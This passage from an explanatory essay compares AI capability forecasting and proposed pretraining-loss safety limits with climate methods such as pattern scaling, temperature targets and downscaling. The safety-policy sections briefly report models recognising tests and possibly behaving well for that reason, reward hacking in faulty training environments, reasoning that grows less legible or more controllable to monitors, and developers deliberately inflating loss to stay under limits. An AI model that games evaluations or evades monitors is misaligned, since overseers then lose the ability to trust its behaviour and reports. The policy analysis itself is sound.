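The line also fails for older models. At a loss of 0.279 it predicts a score of 148.7, but the three Claude Sonnet models with that loss scored between 130 and 140.5. Improvements in Anthropic's post-training since then would explain the gap. The relation between loss and ability may therefore be useful for comparing one company's models over a few months, while its post-training methods stay much the same, but it can mislead when those methods change.

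### Local forcings

The nearest climate counterpart to post-training is a local forcing, which alters one region and barely changes the global mean. Irrigation, for example, cools farmland because some of the sun's energy goes into evaporating the water. Irrigated land covers roughly 3 million square kilometres, or 0.6% of the Earth's surface. If it all cooled by 1 °C and nothing else changed, the global mean would fall by 0.006 °C. Cities warm the local air because buildings and roads store heat and leave less room for plants, which cool the air by evaporation. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC found that urban growth had increased warming in cities but had a negligible effect on the global mean.

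In *Warming of hot extremes alleviated by expanding irrigation*, Thiery, Visser and colleagues (2020) estimated that about a billion people have had a smaller rise in extreme heat because irrigation, a local forcing, expanded during the 20th century. A projection for northern India based on global warming alone could therefore be wrong in much the same way as a forecast of o3's abilities based on its loss.

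Post-training has a broader effect than irrigation, though. Irrigation cools only the places where farmers use it, and most of the planet isn't irrigated. Reinforcement learning has raised scores on many benchmarks at once, enough to change an index that combines them. If Ivanov's estimate applies more widely, about half of the progress in ability happens without any change in loss, whereas no local forcing accounts for close to half of the change in the world's regional climates.

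Unlike post-training, which has no effect on pretraining loss, irrigation does change the global mean temperature, but only very slightly because the irrigated area is small. Better measurements of global temperature could therefore in principle detect the effect of irrigation, while no measurement of pretraining loss could show what a model learned afterwards.

### Pachocki's case for common limits

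Pachocki published OpenAI's losses because he wants developers to use loss as a shared basis for safety standards. He proposes that they agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise to stay within each limit until methods for understanding and monitoring AI had passed a particular milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

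Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss falls to between about 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what those capabilities will be, and says that developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects that current methods for auditing models will work less well at that point and that models will more often recognise when someone is testing them. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at its rate since February 2026, it would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

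机器之心 summarises his reasons for choosing loss. Loss reduces broad ability to one number, and it stays informative after models can answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly. A fall in loss may also signal new abilities before anyone has a test for them. Developers can measure loss before they start reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

A large fall in loss can serve as an early warning to look for new abilities, but it does not show which ones will appear or whether they will be dangerous. Pachocki partly allows for this by proposing that developers agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, before anyone uses them.

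Early reactions mostly concerned practical problems. Davidmanheim warned that a simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not proposed a specific number and that the adjustment was easy. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that developers would keep discovering better training methods under the limit and could then advance very quickly once it ended. Stein-Perlman would prefer limits on computing power, or a required delay before companies start using new models.

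Ajeya Cotra of METR was more positive and said perplexity was a natural quantity to track and to base limits on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the publication the company's most important in some time.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and agreeing that developers need shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it.

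He begins with the gap between loss and ability. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. The published figures support this objection well. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for a solution, but the limit would then have to depend heavily on those other measurements.

Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. According to 机器之心, he describes several ways to do this. For example, developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and a different schedule could leave the loss higher without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning. They could also train the model partly on other objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a company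 would lose nothing by raising it. But to lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results.

Davidmanheim considers a pretrained model's loss harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that deliberately sabotaging it would be fairly easy. A company would find it hard to fake a lower loss to impress people, but could raise its loss with little effort to stay under a limit on ability.

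Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. A company could train a smaller pretrained model much more intensively afterwards, or move some next-token prediction into the later stage. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards. If a reward is badly designed, intensive training can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese press report, reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

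As further support, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training in the same period. An automated audit scored their misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, at 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining therefore behaved better, which Kaplan calls preliminary evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well for that reason. Four models are also too few to show whether pretraining caused the difference.

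Some evidence counts against Kaplan's view, and he acknowledges part of it. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. He still considers a limit on pretraining alone the greater risk, though he has no measurement that directly compares the two dangers.

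Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Kaplan's worries, similar to Stein-Perlman's, that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways of training models. The same worry would apply to limits on many other measures, unless they also restricted research.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model. According to 机器之心, these would include its overall ability, measured with an index such as the ECI, and its ability to evade monitoring. Developers would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that research still involves people. Outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees would test unreleased models, and companies would wait some days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

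This would catch a model like o3, which a limit on loss would miss. But a developer can only calculate a capability index after post-training, so it gives less early warning. An index also depends on its benchmarks, which may not test the ability that turns out to matter. Both proposals need several measurements, and the main disagreement is over how heavily loss should count among them.

Neither company relies on the computing power used in a single training run, which several existing laws use as a threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Although Kaplan criticizes loss as a measure of a model's ability, he says it reflects ability far better than computing power does, because better algorithms now account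 for so much of the progress.

### Temperature targets

Climate policy already uses a limit on a global average. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep global warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. This precedent does not appear in the published arguments over loss limits, but some of the same disagreements arose over the 2 °C target.

In a 2014 *Nature* commentary, *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal*, David Victor and Charles Kennel argued that the target was practically unachievable and allowed governments to appear active while doing little. They also considered global mean temperature a poor measure of stress on the climate, because surface warming had been slow for about 16 years while the oceans had continued to absorb heat. They proposed that governments instead follow several "vital signs", including ocean heat content, CO₂ concentration and high-latitude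 temperatures.

Their proposal resembles Kaplan's, since both would replace a single average with several measurements. The slow surface warming also resembles the years from 2023 to 2025, when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely fell but the models became much more capable. The two cases differ, however, because natural fluctuations slowed surface warming only temporarily, and record temperatures followed, while a model's gains from post-training never appear in its pretraining loss.

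The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf replied to Victor and Kennel on RealClimate that fluctuations of one or two tenths of a degree matter little to a 2 °C limit that the world would approach over decades. He also argued that ocean heat content would be a poor basis for a limit, because the oceans would keep absorbing heat for centuries even if surface temperature stopped rising, and because heat content has little direct connection to most of the harm people suffer from climate change.

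*A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), by Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, accepts global temperature as the best quantity for a target but questions the choice of 2 °C. No scientific assessment had clearly shown that this limit was safe, and science alone cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. The same applies to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70, which comes from extrapolating recent progress. Nobody has shown that models are safe above that range or dangerous below it.

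The argument for basing limits on temperature is harder to apply to loss. Many regional impacts get worse as the planet warms, and the broad pattern at a given level of warming is similar regardless of when the world reaches it. Loss is a much weaker guide to what a finished model can do, as a comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. For loss to serve as a similar basis for limits, developers would also have to limit post-training or keep its methods roughly constant.

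Temperature is also much harder to manipulate than loss. Many independent groups calculate the global mean from thermometers and satellites, and no government can change the result by altering how it measures its own territory. Governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would help them meet a temperature target without cutting emissions. This would not solve ocean acidification and could change rainfall, but the cooling would be real. If a developer raised its reported loss by changing the format of the test text, its model's abilities would stay the same.

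A loss limit would be easier to apply than a temperature limit in one respect. No single country controls the global temperature, so governments must translate a target into a total amount of emissions and then divide it among themselves, which has proved very difficult. A developer can measure its own model's loss during training and stop before reaching the limit. But each company's decision to stop would still depend on whether it trusted its competitors to do the same, and outsiders would need access to the models and the test text to check compliance.

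Knutti and colleagues added that the exact target mattered less than it seemed, because limiting warming to either 1.5 or 2 °C required very similar decisions at the time. AI developers may be less able to postpone choosing an exact limit, because at the 2026 pace OpenAI's loss would pass through Pachocki's entire range in about six weeks.

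## Pattern scaling and curves fitted from loss to score

Simulating a single emissions path with a full climate model can take weeks on a supercomputer and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Planners want local projections for many more paths than scientists can afford to simulate, so scientists often use a shortcut called pattern scaling. It estimates the change in each place by multiplying global mean warming by a fixed coefficient for that place. AI developers similarly want to know how well a large model will do at a task before they pay to train it, and several research groups have fitted curves to predict this.

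### How pattern scaling works

Scientists first run a global climate model on one or more emissions paths. For each year, they record the global mean temperature and the temperature in every grid cell. They then fit a straight line in each cell, with the global mean on one axis and the local temperature on the other. The slope of the line is the cell's coefficient, and the map of all the slopes is the pattern. For a new emissions path, they take the global warming from a much simpler model and multiply it by each slope:

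local change = slope × global change.

Suppose a cell in central Asia has a slope of 1.5 and the world warms by a further 0.8 °C. The cell then warms by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 °C, while an ocean cell with a slope of 0.7 warms by 0.56 °C. The same method works for rainfall, so a cell with a slope of −0.1 mm a day per degree would lose 0.08 mm a day.

The temperature slopes have an area-weighted average of 1 because the global mean is the area-weighted average of the local temperatures. Errors in the pattern therefore cancel over the whole planet, so if the method makes one region too warm, it must make another too cool.

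A slope fitted to one run also picks up some of that run's internal variability. Osborn, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Performance of Pattern-Scaled Climate Projections under High-End Warming. Part I*, reduced this problem by averaging several runs, fitting the line to the whole period instead of comparing its beginning and end, and pooling runs from different emissions paths.

### Tests on temperature and rainfall

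Osborn and colleagues tested how well pattern scaling could reproduce the output of HadGEM2-ES, a British climate model. For up to about 3.5 °C of global warming, the typical error in monthly temperatures over land was less than 0.25 °C. Beyond that the errors grew but stayed small compared with the warming. Five other climate models gave similar results.

At 2 and 4 °C of global warming, the local estimates mostly differed from a single run of HadGEM2-ES by between 0 and 1.25 °C. When they were compared with the average of four runs instead, nearly all the differences were below 0.75 °C and many were below 0.25 °C. Much of the apparent error was therefore internal variability in the single run, which can't be predicted from the global mean.

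Rainfall is a harder test of pattern scaling. Kravitz, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring precipitation pattern scaling methodologies and robustness among CMIP5 models*, averaged runs from 13 climate models in which CO₂ rose by 1% a year until it had roughly quadrupled. Pattern scaling reproduced the average rainfall at the end of these runs with a typical error of 0.03 to 0.04 mm a day, and the error was below 5% in every region. It did worst over the tropical oceans and at high latitudes. When they fitted the pattern to only the first 50 years and used it to project the last 25, the error was about ten times as large, probably because the early signal was weak compared with the noise.

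Averaging 13 models removes a lot of noise and leaves out the differences between them, so this result doesn't mean that anyone can predict the world's rainfall to within 5%. All these tests measure how closely pattern scaling copies a climate model, so if the model has the wrong trend in the tropical Pacific, a perfect copy will have it too.

### A simple method against deep learning

Pattern scaling also did surprisingly well against neural networks. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) tested it on ClimateBench, a benchmark for methods that approximate a climate model with little computation. Methods must estimate the local climate of 2080 to 2100 on an emissions path that was not in their training data. Each target is the average of three runs of one model.

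An earlier entry had given pattern scaling the correct global temperatures, which the other methods had to work out for themselves. To make the comparison fair, Lütjens and colleagues estimated global temperature from cumulative CO₂ emissions with another straight line. They compared the results with published scores, including those of ClimaX, a neural network that other researchers had cited as the best method:

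| Local quantity | Error of pattern scaling | Error of ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rainfall (90th percentile) | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | 6.69 |

Pattern scaling had the lowest error of any method on the first three quantities. It has about 27,700 parameters, two for each grid cell, while ClimaX has 108 million. ClimaX did better on some global averages and on the day-night difference, which depends strongly on aerosols.

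The temperature result was unsurprising because local temperature changes almost linearly with the global mean. Rainfall often does not, so a flexible neural network should have had an advantage in predicting it. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that three runs were too few to average out internal variability. To test this, they used 50 runs of a German model, fitted pattern scaling and a smaller neural network to different numbers of runs, and compared each result with the average of all 50.

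Pattern scaling predicted local rainfall better than the neural network when both were trained on three runs. The two were about equal with six runs, and the network was better with more. With all 50, the network's error was 0.0748 mm a day, compared with 0.0785 for pattern scaling. The network was flexible enough to learn decades-long fluctuations that happened to occur in the training runs, and it reproduced them as if they were a response to emissions. Pattern scaling fits a straight line, which cannot follow these fluctuations but also misses real curves. For temperature, pattern scaling was better with every number of runs tested.

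The differences in rainfall error were always below 0.015 mm a day, so the choice of method may matter little in practice. But the experiment shows that noise in a benchmark can change the ranking. For some sets of three runs, the neural network predicted rainfall better.

### Where pattern scaling fails

Pattern scaling assumes that a degree of global warming has the same local effect whatever caused it. Greenhouse gases spread through the whole atmosphere, so their forcing does not depend on where people emit them. Aerosols stay in the air for a much shorter time and mostly cool the regions near their source.

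Wells, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding pattern scaling errors across a range of emissions pathways*, measured the effect of this difference. They used ten climate models, each with historical runs that included only greenhouse gases and others that included only aerosols. When they used the aerosol pattern to estimate the warming from greenhouse gases, the error exceeded 0.5 °C in the northern mid-latitudes, where the simulated warming was about 2 °C. When they used the greenhouse gas pattern instead, errors were typically below 0.2 °C.

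Real emissions paths contain both kinds of forcing, so the errors are usually smaller, but they can still matter where aerosol emissions are changing quickly. According to a summary by the Australian research centre Climate Extremes, climate models projected more warming in East Asia at 2 °C of global warming than pattern scaling did, mainly because aerosol emissions there were falling.

Rainfall is also sensitive to the mixture of forcings. Rainfall change per degree of warming differs between emissions paths, which *Regional impacts of anthropogenic aerosols on precipitation scaling patterns* attributes to their different aerosol emissions. Kravitz and colleagues tried to solve this by fitting one pattern for CO₂ and another for all other forcings. Over India and East Asia, rain increased in the CO₂ pattern and decreased in the other, probably because of aerosols. Together, the two patterns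 worked well for the high-emissions path they were fitted to. On a low-emissions path, the typical error roughly doubled to about 0.2 mm a day, even though the climate changed much less.

Pattern scaling also fails when global temperature peaks and then falls, because it predicts that every place will peak in the same year as the global mean, while some places respond faster than others. In one model that Wells and colleagues examined, global temperature peaked around the middle of the century but the Arctic kept warming until 2100, so pattern scaling wrongly predicted half a century of Arctic cooling. In another model, Europe's temperature peaked several decades before the global mean. Because part of Europe's cooling coincided with global warming, the fitted slope was almost exactly zero. Pattern scaling therefore predicted no change in Europe, although the model's European temperature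 had risen and fallen substantially.

Wells and colleagues also found that extrapolation produced much larger errors than interpolation. Averaged over the globe and the century, the error from using the wrong pattern was about 0.1 °C when they applied a pattern from a high-emissions path to a lower one, and almost 0.5 °C when they did the reverse. Even so, earlier studies that they cite found that pattern-scaling errors were generally smaller than the disagreements between climate models.

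Pattern scaling works better for some extremes than for others. It worked well for heavy rain in ClimateBench, and the intensity of heavy rain depends closely on the moisture in the air, which rises steadily with temperature. It is less suited to counts of extreme days. In the town described earlier, two summer days a year exceed 36 °C, rising to about five after 1.1 °C of local warming and 17 after 3.3 °C. A straight line through the first two values would give only about 11 days at 3.3 °C. It is better to scale the temperature and then calculate the number of days from it, although this still assumes that the variation from day to day stays the same, because pattern scaling in its simplest form projects only the average climate.

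### Predicting one loss from another

The nearest AI counterpart to local temperature is the loss on one kind of text. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed the formula that Mayilvahanan and colleagues later used to relate text loss to task loss:

second loss = K × (first loss − E₁)ᵏ + E₂.

As before, E₁ and E₂ are the lowest possible losses, and K and k are fitted numbers. If k is 1, the relation is a straight line with slope K, as in pattern scaling. Otherwise, how much a given drop in the first loss lowers the second depends on how low the first loss already is. Suppose a model's first loss has fallen halfway to its minimum. If k is 2, the second loss has already made 75% of its possible improvement, so further reductions in the first loss bring diminishing returns. If k is 0.5, the second loss has made only 29% of its possible improvement.

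Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six datasets, ranging from web pages to pure code. They found diminishing returns when models trained mostly on English were tested on code. Even at their lowest possible loss, such models would predict code much worse than models trained on it. For benchmark questions, k was usually below 1, so the loss on the correct answers fell faster as pretraining loss got lower.

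The researchers then predicted the results of larger models, with 3.3 billion parameters and about 20 times as much computing power as any model used in the fit. In one experiment, they assumed that a developer had already trained a large model on educational web pages and wanted to know how an equally large model would do on a different dataset. They allowed themselves only eight small models trained on the new data. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss on correct answers, as a percentage of the actual loss:

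| Benchmark | Predicted from pretraining loss on the old data | Predicted from computing power | Assuming the new data makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

Both prediction methods were far better than ignoring the change in data. Using the old model's loss helped on three of the four benchmarks, though only slightly on HellaSwag. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that their formula often fails because E₁ and E₂ are hard to estimate. These values describe models with unlimited size and data, so nobody can measure them directly.

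Training data affects these curves much as the mixture of forcings affects a climate pattern. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found different curves for models trained on educational web pages, general web pages and The Pile, which mixes many kinds of source. Even removing duplicate passages from The Pile shifted the curve slightly. In contrast, replacing the transformer with Mamba, which processes text very differently, had little effect. The researchers measured loss per byte of text so that different tokenizers would not distort the comparison.

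### From loss to a score

A developer usually wants to predict a score, which requires a further step. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a formula that Samir Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024:

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b,

where a, b and c are fitted numbers and c is negative, so the score rises as the loss falls. Suppose that a is 10, c is −2 and b is 0.25, the score from guessing on a four-option test. A loss of 2.5 then gives a score of 32%, a loss of 2.0 gives 43% and a loss of 1.5 gives 75%. At a loss of 1.0, the formula gives an impossible 160%. It can therefore describe only part of the range.

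An S-shaped curve avoids this problem because it levels off at both ends:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(s × (loss − m))).

The floor is usually the score from guessing. The curve is steepest at loss m, and s determines how steep it is there. Some researchers use the loss on the task's own answers in the second step instead of the overall loss. According to Lourie and colleagues, Meta's report on its Llama 3 models and a study by Akshita Bhagia and colleagues, both from 2024, used such task-specific losses. A forecast then goes from computing power to task loss to score.

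Scores from small models may provide very little information about the upper part of the curve. For example, two invented curves for a four-option test both have a floor of 25% and an s of 8. Curve A has a ceiling of 95% and an m of 1.0. Curve B has a ceiling of 60%, perhaps because many of the test's answer keys are wrong, and an m of 1.1.

| Task loss | Score on curve A | Score on curve B |
|---|---|---|
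| 1.6 | 26% | 26% |
| 1.4 | 28% | 28% |
| 1.2 | 37% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 59% |

A developer whose small models all had losses of 1.2 or more could not tell these curves apart. At those losses, the scores differ by at most one percentage point, less than the fluctuation Heineman and colleagues found between checkpoints of a single training run. Yet for a larger model with a loss of 0.8, one curve predicts 83% and the other 57%.

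Even if the developer knew the right curve, small errors in the loss could become large errors in the score. On curve A, if the predicted loss is 1.0 and may be off by 10% in either direction, which is about as large as the ARC-Easy error above, the score could be anywhere from 47% to 73%. Near the top of the curve, the same percentage error hardly changes the score, which stays between 91% and 93% for a predicted loss of 0.6.

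Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that Gadre and colleagues claimed to predict only average scores over many carefully selected tasks. Averaging helps, as it does with temperature, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. But a developer can't tell from a predicted average which tasks the model will be able to do.

### From computing power straight to a score

Some researchers leave out the loss and predict scores directly from training compute. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score was an early example. More recently, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2025) fitted a simple formula for benchmark accuracy as a function of training compute and concluded that accuracy rises predictably.

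Predicting scores directly from computing power is similar to two-step prediction when a developer trains a series of models with the same data and methods. Computing power then largely determines the loss, so a single formula can cover both steps. The pattern scaling in ClimateBench also has two steps, with one line fitted from emissions to global temperature and another from global to local temperature. Lütjens and colleagues note that they could have combined the two lines into one, and that they kept them separate only to make the method easier to interpret.

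Keeping the steps apart, however, lets the developer check whether a wrong forecast came from an unexpected loss or from the model doing unexpectedly well or badly for its loss. A formula based on computing power is also tied to one training recipe. Patel and Han found that newer data was worth 12 times as much computing power, which suggests that such a formula can go out of date quickly.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews the conflicting findings. It describes direct forecasts as reliable under controlled conditions, but says the wider effort to extend scaling laws to tasks is much noisier than forecasting loss.

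Scores also depend on how much context, or text supplied along with the question, a model receives. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the amount of context as well as training compute in its formula. The formula accurately described the scores of extended-context versions of two Llama 2 models on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation.

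### How often the curves work

Lourie and colleagues checked how common regular curves are. They took the results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks and classified each task by how its score changed as the loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- On tasks with inverse scaling, models with lower loss did worse.
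- On nonmonotonic tasks, the score changed direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- On noisy tasks, scores improved but varied widely around the trend.
- On trendless tasks, scores showed no clear relation to loss.
- On breakthrough tasks, scores stayed low and then rose steeply, in a way that an S-shaped curve described better.

Most of these were well-known benchmarks, so the irregular cases were not obscure exceptions. Still, the 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, and it doesn't measure the share of all abilities that developers can forecast. Breakthrough tasks, for instance, follow a curve, but it is hard to extrapolate from below the steep part.

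The conclusion could also depend on which validation text researchers used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4's web pages, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on program code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to score much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the models trained on RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on web pages, but those trained on C4 looked better when it was measured on code.

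The two comparisons used the same models and scores, and differed only in how loss was measured. C4 contains little code, so models trained on it probably predict code worse than their general ability would suggest, which makes their scores look high for their loss. The same problem could affect comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both measure loss on private code.

Changes in the experimental setup had similar effects. Lourie and colleagues looked at ten tasks that also appeared in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, and measured the loss of both sets of models on C4. Three tasks illustrate the differences:

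| Task | Models from Gadre and colleagues | Models from Magnusson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Score changed direction | Regular improvement |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Visible trend | No clear trend |
| MMLU | Improvement | Improvement, but with a different shape and amount of noise |

The two studies used different model designs and prompts, and their versions of CommonsenseQA had different numbers of answer choices. For BoolQ, the explanation is simply that the models from Magnusson and colleagues covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show. Lourie and colleagues excluded another benchmark, SIQA, after finding that one version of the testing software contained wrong answers. Some irregular curves may therefore come from faulty or limited measurements, and better experiments could make more tasks predictable.

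These results are compatible with the perplexity-capability correspondence that Lourie and Cho later defended, since models with equal loss can have equal scores even if the curve from loss to score falls or jumps.

### Where the two methods are alike

Pattern scaling and the curves fitted from loss to score both use one average to predict many specific outcomes, and both fail when something changes those outcomes without a matching change in the average. Aerosols do this in climate. For language models, the closest parallel is a change of training data, which alters how a given loss relates to the score on each task. Post-training is an even stronger case, since it changes scores but leaves the pretraining loss as it was. Researchers in either field can fit separate relations for separate causes, but the trouble Kravitz and colleagues had with the low-emissions path suggests that this may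 not be enough.

Pattern scaling and curves fitted from loss to score also both need a signal that is strong relative to the noise. A rainfall pattern from the first 50 years of a simulation was unreliable for much the same reason that BoolQ showed no trend in models with similar losses. Noise can also mislead researchers about which method predicts better. A more flexible curve may fit a few small models better but predict the next one worse, as the neural network did when it was trained on only three climate runs.

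Pattern scaling's failure after peak warming has no close counterpart in pretraining. Ice and oceans respond slowly, so the Arctic can be different when the world cools back to 1.5 °C than it was when the world first warmed to that level. Language models trained on the same data tend to perform similarly at the same loss, however they reached it. For these models, loss may therefore summarize the model's state better than global mean temperature summarizes the climate's.

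The methods differ most in the relation they fit. Local temperature is nearly a linear function of the global mean, so two numbers can describe the relation. A benchmark score has a floor, a ceiling and often a steep section in between, so it behaves more like the number of dangerously hot days than like the temperature. Predicting the loss on a task's answers is more similar to pattern scaling, and it is also the step that works best.

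Climate scientists also have an advantage in choosing where to fit the line. They can simulate a world 4 °C warmer and apply the pattern from that simulation to a path that stops at 2 °C, which is interpolation. An AI developer could do the same when planning a small model after training a large one. But a developer planning its most capable model yet has only weaker models to learn from and must extrapolate. Wells and colleagues found much larger errors when extrapolating than when interpolating.

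## Statistical downscaling and maps learned from many models

Pattern scaling estimates every local change from one number, the rise in global mean temperature. Statistical downscaling uses more of a climate model's output, such as winds and air pressure over a region, and uses weather records to translate it into local temperature or rainfall. AI researchers have similarly begun to replace the average loss with more detailed measurements, or to predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. All these methods fit a relation to past cases, and that relation may not hold for a warmer climate or a stronger language model.

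### Two ways to use weather records

Global climate models reproduce large weather systems well, but their output is unreliable below a certain scale, called the minimum skilful scale (Benestad 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Downscaling Global Climate Model Future Projections*). Perfect prognosis, the approach scientists have traditionally used most for climate change, needs only the output above that scale. Scientists fit a relation between past large-scale weather and measurements at a local station, then apply it to the large-scale weather that a climate model projects for the future.

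Suppose the winter records of a mountain valley fit the line

daily rain in mm = 2 + 0.6 × westerly wind in metres per second,

where the wind is an average over a region hundreds of kilometres wide. An average wind of 5 metres per second brings 5 mm of rain a day. If a climate model projects a wind of 6 metres per second, the line gives 5.6 mm.

This calculation leaves out moisture. Air that is 2 °C warmer can hold about 14% more water vapour, so the same wind might bring 6.4 mm. If past winters differed a lot in wind and little in temperature, the line could fit the records very well and still miss this effect.

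The other approach corrects the climate model's own rainfall. In quantile mapping, scientists rank the days in a simulation of the past and the days in the local record, and pair the values that have the same rank. Suppose the wettest 1% of days begin at 40 mm in the model and at 60 mm in the rain gauge. A modelled 40 mm then becomes 60 mm. If the model's threshold rises to 44 mm in the future, a version of the method that keeps the same ratio gives

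44 × 60 / 40 = 66 mm.

The modelled and the corrected values both rise by 10%.

Adding the missing 20 mm instead of multiplying gives 64 mm, a rise of less than 7%. A third version is based on how 44 mm ranked among the model's past days. If 0.5% of past days reached 44 mm in the model and 0.5% reached 75 mm at the gauge, the corrected future value is 75 mm, a rise of 25%. All three versions correct the past threshold from 40 mm to 60 mm, so comparing that threshold with the gauge cannot show which version to trust.

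### What correction cannot repair

In *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations* (2017), Douglas Maraun and colleagues showed that such corrections can produce implausible climate changes and cannot overcome major errors in the climate model. Scientists usually check a correction by fitting it to one part of the record and testing it on another, but this does not reveal when they have misused the correction. Quantile mapping makes the distribution of simulated past rainfall match the record almost by design, whatever caused the mismatch.

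For example, suppose a storm track passes directly over a town, but a climate model puts the track 500 km too far south. The model therefore gives the town too little rain, and quantile mapping raises the modelled rainfall to the observed level. If warming moves both tracks 300 km north, the real town gets drier because the real track moves away from it, but the modelled town gets wetter because the modelled track moves closer. Quantile mapping then enlarges the modelled change, which already has the wrong sign.

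Quantile mapping also does not change the order of the days. If a model's dry spells are too short, rescaling the rain on wet days does not lengthen them. Mapping one coarse grid cell to ten rain gauges gives all ten their heaviest rain on the same day, which would exaggerate floods on a river that drains the whole area.

### Testing on a simulated future

Perfect prognosis and quantile mapping both assume stationarity, meaning that a relation fitted to past data will still hold in a changed future climate. Dixon and Lanzante (2018) write in *Evaluating the performance of statistical downscaling and bias correction methods* that all such methods make an assumption of this kind. There is no straightforward way to test it without future observations, according to a presentation by the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, a US government climate research centre (GFDL, 2014).

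The laboratory's researchers designed an indirect test, described in *Evaluating the stationarity assumption in statistically downscaled climate projections* (Dixon et al., 2016). They treated the simulated past and future from an unusually detailed global climate model as observations, and used a blurred version of the same output in place of an ordinary global model's. They fitted the downscaling method to the simulated past, applied it to the blurred future and compared the result with the detailed future.

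Dixon and colleagues tried this on one method for downscaling daily maximum temperatures late in the 21st century, and found that the method performed worst along coasts, in summer and under greater warming. Coasts are probably difficult because a coarse grid cell there mixes land and sea, which warm at different rates.

*Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate* (Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues, 2018), a later study with the same design, found that statistical downscaling generally adds considerable value but can be badly wrong in certain well-defined circumstances. Historical data alone could not have revealed these failures, which is strong evidence against relying on a good fit to the past. However, the detailed model's future may differ from the real one, so passing this test shows only that a method can handle one simulated change in climate.

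### Machine learning in downscaling

Neural networks can fit much more complicated relations than a straight line, which makes the choice of test more important. DeepSD, an influential method from 2017, was trained on daily data from 1980 to 2005 and tested on daily data from 2006 to 2014. Benestad objects that such a test measures how well a method reproduces recent weather. A network with many adjustable parameters should do well at that, but this doesn't show how well it would do in a climate unlike the one in its training data.

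Benestad recommends predicting the statistics of local weather instead of the weather on each day. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, with an average of 8 mm on each wet day, and the amounts follow an exponential distribution. The chance that a day has more than 40 mm is then

0.3 × e^(−40/8) = 0.2%,

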